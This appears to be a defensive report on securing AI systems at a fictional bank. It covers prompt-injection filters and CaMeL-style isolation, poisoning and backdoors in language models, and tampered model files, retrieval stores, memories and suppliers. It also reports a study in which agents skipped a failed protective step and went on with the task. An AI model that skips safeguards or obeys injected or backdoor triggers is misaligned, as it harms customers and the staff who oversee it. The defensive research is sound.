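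A filter is a separate classifier that checks a document before the main model reads it, or checks the model's output, and blocks anything that looks like an attack. It works with any model. Simple filters search for suspicious phrases. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this approach fragile because an attacker can change the script, the characters or the language without changing the meaning. Better filters use a trained model, but attackers can try to fool that model too.

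*The Attacker Moves Second* is the most thorough test of these methods. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed wordings, tried them on the defended system and revised the most promising ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

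| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; prompt sandwiching | Mark text or repeat the request | Above 95% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Run the task again with a different request and compare the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, and some of the 12 were meant mainly for jailbreaks. Still, most of the defences failed against an attacker who adapted to them, and combining several filters did not solve the problem.

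These attackers had unusual advantages. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters they could see the filter's confidence score after each try, whereas a stranger who emails a complaint to Tarnbrook sees only an acknowledgement. However, the human participants had limited information and feedback, and they still succeeded in every scenario the researchers gave them. On a subset where both methods were tried, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

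Later results for safeguards are more encouraging, though they come mostly from developers testing their own products. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5 and no safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The original safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, but an improved version reduced it to 1.4%. Products with the same description can evidently differ a lot in effectiveness, so a bank should ask a filter's supplier for results against adaptive attacks.

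Combining filters with other checks also helps. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent framework that strips hidden characters from incoming text, tags each passage with its source, checks proposed actions and limits the tools the agent can use. If the framework diagnoses an attack, it restores an earlier saved state. Its four layers of defence cut attack success by about 42% on average compared with an unprotected agent, which is a useful improvement, but many attacks still succeeded.

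False alarms are a particular problem for a complaints desk because honest complaints often contain instructions. An annoyed customer might easily write "Disregard your last letter and refund me." Suppose one complaint in 10,000 contains an attack and the filter wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Staff would then check about 200 honest complaints for every attack, and might miss the attack among them. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but also flag more honest complaints.

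The filter also has to run whether or not the agent chooses to call it. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to complete a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it. The researchers made that step fail, without injecting any instructions. In 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally, the agent went on without the protection, compared with nine of 247 runs in which a random step had failed. Most of the unprotected runs still completed the task, so a check of the final result would have missed the problem. Tarnbrook should therefore run its filter in ordinary code and send the complaint to a handler if the filter doesn't answer. If the filter were a tool for the agent to call, an attacker who could overload it might get the agent to skip it.

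Despite these weaknesses, a filter is worth having. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors limited but useful, since they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks. But a bank can't rely on one to protect anything whose loss would cause it serious harm.

### CaMeL: keeping outside text away from decisions

The third family of defences is based on the assumption that any model that reads untrusted text may follow instructions in it. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed that an application should use two models. One plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues extended this idea in a system called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning).

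Suppose a handler at Tarnbrook types, "Send the customer's March statement to the address in her letter." *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on CaMeL, describes the parts that would process this request. A simplified plan might look like this:

```
letter    = read_letter(case)
address   = reader_model("Find the reply address", letter)
statement = get_statement(customer, "March")
send_email(to=address, attachment=statement)
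```

1. The planning model receives only the handler's request, which the system trusts. It writes the plan in a restricted form of Python before anyone has opened the letter, so the letter can't add a step.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan line by line. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. At the second line, the interpreter passes the letter to the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an email address.
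4. The interpreter stores the address as a variable. The planning model can refer to the variable by name but doesn't read its contents, so an instruction hidden there can't reach it.
5. The interpreter attaches labels to each value. The address carries a label showing that it came from an outsider's letter, and the statement carries one showing that it is Mrs Okafor's private data. If the reading model combined the two in a summary, the summary would carry both labels.
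6. Before sending the email, the interpreter compares the labels with the bank's policy. If the policy allows statements to go only to an address on the customer's file, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the handler.

The labels matter because the first four steps would not have stopped a theft. An injected letter could make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the interpreter would carry out the handler's plan using that address. Separating the models protects the choice of actions, but the labels and policy are needed to protect the data those actions use.

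Someone at the bank has to write a policy for every tool and decide which sources may supply each argument, and this is most of the work. The assistant can't finish ordinary tasks if the policies are too strict, but private data can leave through a step that the plan allows if they are too loose.

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, reports that CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting or sandwiching on AgentDojo, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. It also predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by contrast, reports that in a new run with policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but its ability to complete tasks collapsed. With the checks off, injections succeeded in 138 of 141 trials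 in one category of attack with the model MiMo-v2.5.

The reruns suggest that CaMeL's policies account for much of its protection and much of its loss of usefulness. A bank therefore can't rely on either paper's general conclusions and has to write its own policies, then count how many ordinary tasks still succeed. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for a newer design called Randori, which would be a considerable advance if other teams can reproduce the result.

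In two of the failures in the reruns, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, the planning model wrote a loop that ran whatever tool the file named. The plan came from a trusted request, but that request gave the file's author control of the agent.

A similar case caused one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation. The user asks the agent to make a payment described in a document, and an attacker has written the document. CaMeL's designers considered this outside what the system was meant to prevent, and three other systems ran into the same small group of cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats this as a limit of the whole approach, because tracking where data came from can't show whether the user was right to trust it. Such requests are routine for a bank's payment agent, because paying a bill means paying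 whoever the bill names. The bank needs another source for the payee, such as a list of accounts the customer has already confirmed.

### Simpler patterns for narrower tasks

An application with one well-defined job may not need a planning model or a label on every value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

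| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action chosen from the list, if the attacker wrote the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no; the application then combines the answers | Get the wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
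| Two models | A planning model uses tools; a reading model handles outside text without tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary code runs | Change the values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's wording once it has served its purpose | Influence the search or summary made before the deletion |

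The action selector gives the strongest protection and the least flexibility. A bank's chatbot could use it to send a customer to the right settings page, because the model only has to match the request to an action on a list. The chatbot couldn't use it to answer a question about an unusual charge, because the model would have to read the transaction first.

Map-reduce suits an insurer that receives hundreds of invoices. If one model reads them all together, a hidden line in one garage's invoice can affect how the model treats every other garage. With a separate model for each invoice, the line can affect only the results for the invoice that contains it. However, no model can then detect patterns across invoices, such as two garages billing for the same repair, so ordinary code has to look for them in the extracted fields.

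Context minimisation protects against the user as well as outsiders. In one case study, a medical chatbot collects a patient's symptoms, consults a doctor and explains the diagnosis. Deleting the patient's messages before the model writes its explanation makes it harder for the patient to manipulate the answer. The model's summary of the symptoms could still contain an instruction from the patient, so a stricter version replaces the summary with a form that has no free text. This keeps instructions out, but the form can't record a symptom that its designers forgot to include.

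None of these patterns prevents a permitted output from being false or incomplete. A summary can leave out an allergy, and a chatbot that may only quote a medicine's leaflet can still skip the paragraph on who shouldn't take it. In the recruitment case, using a separate model for each CV prevents one candidate from discrediting the others, but a candidate can still get the model to report ten years' experience that they don't have.

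That candidate could also have typed "ten years' experience" in visible text. A sensible standard for an isolated design is that injecting an instruction should gain the attacker little more than an ordinary lie in the same document would. Banks and insurers have long dealt with such lies, and their usual checks still apply, such as asking an employer for a reference or a garage for photographs. But an attacker can hide a lie where only the model will read it, so staff still need to see the original document.

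### The choice for the complaints assistant

Tarnbrook's assistant follows almost the same steps for every complaint, so the bank doesn't need a model to plan them. Its engineers can write the plan once, in ordinary code, and use two separate models for the parts that need language. This design borrows from several of the patterns, and the bank doesn't have to build a full CaMeL system.

1. Ordinary code matches the complaint to a customer and obtains the credential for that customer's record.
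2. A filter scans the complaint. If it flags something or doesn't answer, a handler deals with the complaint without the assistant.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, receives the complaint and its attachments. It fills in a form with the type of complaint (from a fixed list), the product, the dates and the amount claimed. It also writes a plain-text summary that only the handler sees.
4. Ordinary code checks that each date is a date and each amount is a number. It then fetches the matching transactions and the relevant policy.
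5. A writing model drafts a reply from the form, the transactions and the policy. It never sees the letter or the summary.
6. Ordinary code works out any goodwill payment from a scale in the policy, and the handler decides whether to send the reply and release the money.

Outsiders can write the reference lines on transfers, so the code removes those lines before the writing model sees the transactions. The assistant saves the form, not the free-text summary, as its case note.

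An instruction hidden in a complaint can now produce a misleading summary or a wrong entry on the form. A wrong entry could lead to an unsuitable reply or an undeserved payment, up to the £100 limit and subject to the handler's approval. The hidden instruction can't trigger a search for another customer, choose who receives an email or change the payee. Meta's Rule of Two would still call for supervision, which the handler provides. Tarnbrook also picks a reading model that does well on injection tests, so that handlers have fewer false summaries to catch.

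This arrangement takes more staff time. Suppose 400 complaints arrive each day. The filter wrongly flags eight, and another 48 don't fit the form, perhaps because they concern three products and a branch manager's conduct. Each of these 56 takes a handler ten minutes longer than before. The other 344 drafts are stiffer because the writing model doesn't receive the customer's own words, and each needs two more minutes of editing. The extra work comes to 1,248 minutes, or nearly 21 hours, a day, which would occupy about three of Tarnbrook's 60 handlers.

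Handlers also can no longer give the assistant unplanned jobs, such as comparing a complaint with everything the branch received last month. The bank could add a CaMeL-style planner later if there are enough of these jobs to justify writing the policies.

The extra editing time would be the easiest drawback to remove, because the bank could let the writing model read the letter, which would immediately improve the drafts. But an injected instruction could then put a fraudster's phone number into a reply under the bank's name, and a tired handler might send it. Tarnbrook decides to keep the letter away from the writing model and accept the extra two minutes of editing.

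## Checking models, stored knowledge and suppliers

Keeping customers' letters away from the writing model protects Tarnbrook Bank only against text in complaints. The assistant also depends on a language model trained on public web text, a scoring model saved in a file, an index of policies and closed cases, old case notes, open-source packages, and connections to other companies' services. Anyone who can alter one of these can influence the assistant without writing to the bank.

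### Poisoned training data

Poisoning a model's training data can shift its answers on a subject for every user. It can also install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested how false medical text in training data affects a model's answers. They started with The Pile, a public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They replaced some of the real text with convincing false articles written by GPT-3.5, then trained models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. TechSpot reports that when false text made up 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives a different measure, a 4.8% increase in harmful completions.

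The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, so a hospital can't treat good benchmark results as evidence of clean training data. The researchers' remedy was to check the models' answers with a program that picks out medical terms and compares each claim with a database of established biomedical facts. NYU Langone, where the team works, reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful output. About one in five of its flags was a false alarm, and that proportion would be higher in a hospital where harmful answers are rarer than in the experiment.

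Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

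A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to plant and does little harm, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by commercial standards. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting their chosen documents into the training set.

Alber's team had estimated that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 false articles. The 250-document result doesn't prove that estimate too high, because that attack used an invented trigger phrase that appears nowhere in the clean text. A false claim about a vaccine competes with all the other text about vaccines in the training data, so attacks on a model's general knowledge may still need more documents as that data grows.

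Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted web comment would reach a training set. In their simulation, 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. The attacker could do this with automated comments, but the calculation assumes that every page with comments is open to them, so moderators and spam filters would raise the number of pages needed.

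Evidence is mixed on whether larger models keep more of a planted behaviour after clean training. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over its rival. Clean instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and under 15% in one with 709 million parameters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that larger models kept more of a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command. After clean training, the backdoor worked within 32 tries on 13.1% of test requests in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and on 92.7% in one with 4 billion. Ordinary benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoor.

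The 92.7% figure applies to a trigger that occurs naturally in the target's own requests. When the attacker had to plant a rare trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Both results used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, the planted trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests in a single training run. The two teams also planted different things, which may explain why model size had opposite effects. A bank cannot use either result to estimate how likely a backdoor is in a leading commercial model.

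An organisation that fine-tunes a model, training it further on its own examples, has a smaller collection to protect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training (2026)*, poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave the attack a success rate above 90%. A later round of clean training deactivated that backdoor, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived a similar round, so retraining isn't a dependable repair. It is better to record who supplied and edited each example, have a second person review a sample, and keep a protected copy of the approved set.

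Tarnbrook can do this for its vulnerability score, which it trained on past complaints. For the hosted language model, it can only ask the supplier where the training text came from and how the supplier checks for backdoors. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the deployed agent does, because a backdoored agent still has to take an action that a monitor can see. The single-customer credential and the £100 payment cap limit the damage a backdoor can do, just as they do for a letter containing injected instructions.

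### Model files that run code

A malicious model file can run an attacker's code as soon as a program loads it, before anyone uses the model. Python programs often save models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so an attacker can add harmful ones that run with the permissions of whoever loads the file. Fraud-scoring models and credit scorecards are as exposed as language models, because data-science teams commonly save them in this format.

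Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, so the file contains no code for the loading program to run. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has a restricted mode for older files that rejects unexpected instructions and has been the default since January 2025. Earlier versions of this mode had a flaw that let a crafted file run code, so an organisation needs an up-to-date library as well as the right setting.

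| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safer format | Loading the numbers runs no code from the file | How the model behaves; any program supplied with it |
| Fingerprint | The file is the one the organisation approved | Whether the approved file was safe |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the signer's training data was clean, or someone stole the key |
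| Scan | The file contains none of the dangerous instructions the scanner recognises | Instructions that the scanner doesn't recognise |

If a developer unknowingly trained a model on poisoned text, then signed it and published it in Safetensors, the file would pass all four checks with its backdoor intact.

The checks must also cover everything that comes with the model. Some models need their own Python code, which the loading library will run if the user allows it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count adapters (small files that modify a model) and tokenizers (which split text into tokens) among the parts an attacker could tamper with. Tarnbrook opens unfamiliar files on a machine with no network connection and no credentials. After approval, it records a fingerprint of every file in the bill of materials, and its live servers won't load a file that doesn't match.

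### Planted documents in a retrieval store

Most retrieval systems convert each stored passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then return the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A planted passage must be among those few to have any effect, so it has to resemble a likely question more closely than the genuine passages do. An attacker who can guess what staff will ask can write such a passage.

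The model then has to base its answer on the planted passage. It usually does, because the developer has instructed it to answer from the retrieved documents and it often has no other source for, say, a bank's refund policy. Several planted passages that agree will seem to confirm one another. A planted passage can be a false statement with no instruction in it, so a prompt injection filter may miss it.

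*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits (2025)* describes PoisonedRAG as the first attack designed to corrupt a retrieval system's knowledge. Its designers planted five passages for each target question in a collection of millions, and the attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2026)* found smaller but still serious effects in medical imaging assistants. On true-or-false questions about a set of chest X-rays, GPT-4o's accuracy was 67.4% without retrieval, 89.6% with clean retrieval and 77.9% when one search method drew on a poisoned store. A hospital that only compared accuracy before and after it introduced retrieval would see an improvement and miss the attack. Poisoning reduced accuracy from 70.2% to 39.6% on one set of tissue images, but by only about one percentage point on a second set of X-rays.

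*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that injected instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for deployed systems that retrieve documents. The same seems true of false documents, since an attacker with access to the document store may need only a few and doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model.

The main protection is to control who can write to the store. At Tarnbrook, only the policy team can publish to the policy index, and a second person approves each change. Closed cases contain customers' own words, so the bank keeps them in a separate index and never uses them as a source for its rules. Otherwise a customer's claim that "the bank always refunds this fee" could be retrieved months later and treated as policy.

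*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the source, age, rank and fingerprint of each retrieved passage. A changed fingerprint can reveal that someone altered a passage after approval, but fingerprints can't show whether the original was true. The log can also expose a passage that keeps appearing in unrelated sessions. After each update to the index, Tarnbrook runs 50 common questions, and the policy team looks at any that now return different passages.

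### Memory that outlasts the session

A customer falsely claims in a letter that a manager has agreed to waive all future charges. On Monday an assistant summarises the letter and saves the summary as a case note, and the application clears the context. On Thursday the customer writes again, and a different handler opens the case. The assistant reads about the waiver in the bank's own records, where nothing shows that the claim came from the customer. Improving the bank's filter on Tuesday would not have removed the note.

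Shared memory is more dangerous because a note saved in one customer's case may affect another's. *AgentPoison* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured attacks on the memories and knowledge stores of three kinds of agent, including one that works with health records. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with less than 0.1% of the stored entries poisoned, and the agents' normal performance fell by 1% or less. The attacker needed to write to the store and get a trigger into a later request, which is more access than a stranger sending a letter usually has.

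Tarnbrook's assistant saves a form instead of a summary, which keeps free text out of its memory, but the amounts and dates on the form may still be false. The bank therefore marks each entry as either the customer's claim or something its own systems confirmed. It also links whatever the assistant saves to its source document, so staff who discover a malicious letter can delete everything saved from it. To check that cases stay separate, a tester puts a harmless made-up fact in a test complaint, then looks for it in a new session and in another customer's case.

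### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, without having to manipulate its model. Drift answers visitors to a company's website and passes their enquiries to systems such as Salesforce. To allow this, each customer had given Drift an OAuth token that let it use the customer's Salesforce data without a password.

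According to accounts by Salesloft and Google, the theft happened in four steps:

1. Between March and June 2025, attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores program code.
2. They got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.
3. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used those tokens to query customers' Salesforce databases. They searched the results for passwords and cloud access keys that might open further systems.
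4. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens. Google later found that the attackers had also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen.

Google estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. The best-documented confirmations are from technology companies that supply regulated firms, including Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, rather than from banks, insurers or hospitals. The insurer Allianz Life also lost customer records from a cloud CRM system that summer, but the attackers got in through social engineering, not Drift.

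A regulated firm can still be exposed through a supplier's records. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in support cases that attackers had copied, and replaced them all. A bank whose staff had pasted a password into a supplier's support ticket would have had to replace that password too.

Okta, which sells login software, reported that attackers tried to use a stolen token to access its Salesforce system and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This protection is inexpensive when the supplier connects from fixed addresses. For each connection, Tarnbrook also records what the token can read, when it expires and who can cancel it, and sets an alert for unusually large queries. It cancels tokens for products it no longer uses, because an abandoned credential can let attackers in, as one did at Klue.

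### Compromised packages and connectors

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets an application call many companies' language models through one interface. Applications that use it often hold access keys for several model suppliers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. Both collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. The malicious code in 1.82.8 could run whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

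LiteLLM's maintainers traced the incident to their build system's security scanner, Trivy, which attackers had compromised a few days earlier. PyPI withdrew the two versions within hours. The maintainers said customers using LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because that image specified exact package versions.

An organisation can get the same protection by fixing the version and fingerprint of every package and installing only from an internal copy. It can also wait a few days before accepting new releases, except for urgent security fixes. Build systems need separate credentials with few rights, because a malicious package may run there before the application reaches customers.

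Connectors need an extra check because they supply text as well as code. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server sends a description of each tool it provides, and the description goes into the model's context. A supplier, or someone who has broken into its server, could add instructions to that description without changing the bank's code.

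*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner for these problems. The scanner flags connectors from unverified sources, suspicious tool descriptions and differences from an approved baseline. It found 40 of 42 known flaws in a set of test programs and configurations, with six false alarms, while a general-purpose scanner found only 10. The researchers built both the scanner and the test set, so it may find a smaller share of flaws in other organisations' code. Tarnbrook saves an approved copy of each tool description, and its application blocks any changed description until an engineer has read it.

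### When a supplier changes the model

A supplier can change a hosted model after the bank has tested and approved it. Many suppliers offer a general name that always refers to their latest version and a dated name that refers to a fixed one. If an application calls the general name, its behaviour may change without any release by the bank. Using the dated name is called version pinning.

Pinning a model does not stop the supplier from changing the filters around it or the machines that run it. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults degraded some of Claude's answers, although Anthropic had not replaced the models. One fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. A pinned model also keeps its old weaknesses, while newer models may resist injection better. The supplier will eventually retire the pinned model.

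Tarnbrook therefore retests on a schedule as well as before each planned change. It keeps 300 past complaints with personal details removed, each paired with its correct form. Suppose the approved reading model fills in 291 forms correctly and its replacement 279. A form-by-form comparison shows that 15 got worse and three got better. If the two models were equally good, each changed form would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The bank keeps the old version while its engineers examine the 15 failures. It also reruns its injection tests, because a model that is better at filling in forms can be worse at ignoring hidden instructions.

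The bank can do this only if the old version is still available, so it needs suitable contract terms. Tarnbrook asks its model supplier for:

- a fixed version that stays available for at least 12 months;
- 90 days' notice before the supplier retires it;
- notice of changes to filters and hosting as well as to the model;
- notice within 24 hours of any incident that may have exposed the bank's data or credentials;
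- a current list of subcontractors, with advance notice of new ones.

A large supplier may refuse some of these terms. If it needs to fix a security flaw immediately, the bank should accept notice afterwards and retest at once. If the supplier won't commit to a fixed version, Tarnbrook can run its daily tests more often and have handlers take over when the results fall below an agreed level.

The supplier of the case-management software has meanwhile answered the bank's question about the attachment summariser. The summariser uses a model, identified only by a general name, from a company that Tarnbrook had never assessed and that keeps documents for 30 days. Tarnbrook leaves the feature off. It already pays for a reading model that can summarise attachments, and using that one means one fewer company to check.

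## Protecting models that diagnose, score or detect fraud

Tarnbrook Bank also runs a model that scores each card payment for fraud. Prompt injection doesn't work on it, but an attacker who controls some of its numeric inputs can still get a wrong score. A hospital's imaging model has the same weakness, since its input is a grid of pixel values. Attackers can also use a model's answers to copy it, or to work out whose records it was trained on.

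### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a predictive model gives the wrong output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a simple way to make one, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here *x* is the original input, written as a list of numbers, *x′* is the altered input, *θ* is the set of parameters the model learned in training, and *y* is the correct answer. The loss *L* measures how far the model's output is from *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* is how fast the loss rises as each number in the input increases, and the sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 if the number has no effect). The attacker therefore moves every number by the same small amount, *ε*, in the direction that raises the loss.

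Suppose a fraud score is a weighted sum of 100 features, such as the amount and the time of day, all converted to a common scale and each with a weight of 0.05. A fraudster who wants a lower score moves every feature down by 0.1. Each move lowers the score by only 0.005, but together they lower it by

$$100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

If the bank holds payments that score above 2.0, a payment that would have scored 2.3 now scores 1.8 and goes through.

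Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out. If each feature moved up or down at random, the score would typically change by about √100 × 0.005 = 0.05, a tenth of the change the fraudster achieved. A model can therefore handle noisy everyday data well and still be easy to fool deliberately. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, and a 256 by 256 pixel image has 65,536. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that changes of 0.004, about one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans and 6.4% on MRI.

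One network in the 2014 paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a high confidence score does not show that an input is genuine. The paper concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums, but that explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

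### What a real fraudster can change

A fraudster can choose the shop, the amount and the time of a payment, but not the age of the account or the customer's past spending. If they control only 20 of the 100 features, they can lower the score by at most 0.1, to 2.2, and the bank still holds the payment.

The altered payment also has to be worth making. Suppose a £900 purchase on a stolen card gets through 10% of the time and a £40 purchase 80% of the time. The fraudster can expect £90 from the first and £32 from the second, so lowering the amount fools the model more often but earns less. Many small purchases could make up the difference, which is why banks also count payments per card.

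The formula needs the model's parameters, which the bank keeps secret. The fraudster could train a substitute, but *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) points out that this usually takes labelled fraud data, which is hard to get. Imitating the cardholder is easier because it requires only genuine payments, and nearly all payments are genuine. Fraudsters can also invent a payment from scratch, which the formula doesn't account for.

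Real attackers may not use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites research by Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence that any real intruder had used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, were more practical. Trial and error seems the more likely method in fraud detection too, although it is a different field.

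### Attacks that respect a lender's rules

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these restrictions matter. They trained neural networks on public loan and payment data, then ran an attack that could change each standardised feature by up to 0.1.

When the attack ignored the rules of the data, nearly all the altered records were impossible. A card might be partly Visa and partly Mastercard, or a loan's instalment might not match its amount, interest rate and term. A lender's ordinary checks would reject such records. The researchers then built the rules into the attack, so it repaired the record after every step. The strictest version could also change only the fields an attacker controls. A borrower can misstate their income or the purpose of the loan, but can't edit a credit bureau's files.

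| Data | Ignores the rules; invalid records discarded | Follows the main validity rules | Also changes only fields the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

Each figure is the average number of valid records on which the attack changed the model's answer. The Lending Club test set had about 26,800 loans, so the strictest attack changed the answer on roughly one in ten. A lender that ran only the first test would have found about four changed answers and concluded that its model was safe.

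The loan model relied heavily on what borrowers say about themselves, while the online-payment model relied more on fields that only the platform can set. A lender can therefore reduce its exposure by checking stated income against payslips, or by giving less weight to anything it can't check, before it buys any special defence.

The counts don't translate directly into losses because they include every changed answer. Some may be cases where a good borrower was made to look bad, which no applicant would want. The attack also used the network's gradients and did not account for profit. Decision-tree models, which are common in fraud detection, have no gradients to use, and Zeng and colleagues tested them only with attacks that ignored the rules.

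### Attacks on medical images

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* that the US healthcare system gave people a motive and an opportunity to attack imaging models. According to *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the argument, official guidelines often require coverage for a procedure once a diagnosis meets set criteria, so someone paid for the procedure could profit from an altered image. Scans are also highly standardised, so an alteration doesn't have to survive changes in lighting or position. Many published models share a basic design, which makes attacks easier to reuse. The motive is plausible, although a dishonest clinic has simpler options, such as submitting another patient's scan.

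In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested attacks on a model that outlines thyroid nodules. The attacker could not see the model's parameters but could submit 500 altered versions of an image and see the outline the model returned for each. The attacker could also measure progress against the correct outline, drawn by a radiologist. A real attacker would seldom have that outline, and the researchers call their experiment a worst-case test.

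The score for each outline is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the radiologist's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1. Adding ultrasound-like speckle near the nodule's edge reduced the average score from 0.76 to 0.47. An attack on the image's texture reduced it to 0.65. A general-purpose attack with the same number of queries reduced it only to 0.75, so knowledge of ultrasound helped the attacker considerably.

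Doctors sometimes base treatment on a nodule's size, so an inaccurate outline could affect care, but the study did not follow any clinical decisions. It used 31 test images from one institution and a research model rather than a commercial one. Other studies need even more caution. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven models using chest X-rays and other medical images, but none of the models had been trained for the medical tasks, so the attacks' high success rates are no guide to clinical risk.

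To harm a patient, an attacker would also have to change the image on its way from the scanner to the model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that much attack research assumes attackers have access that would itself indicate a bigger security problem. Someone who can rewrite scans in a hospital's archive could swap two patients' names and do as much damage without knowing anything about the model.

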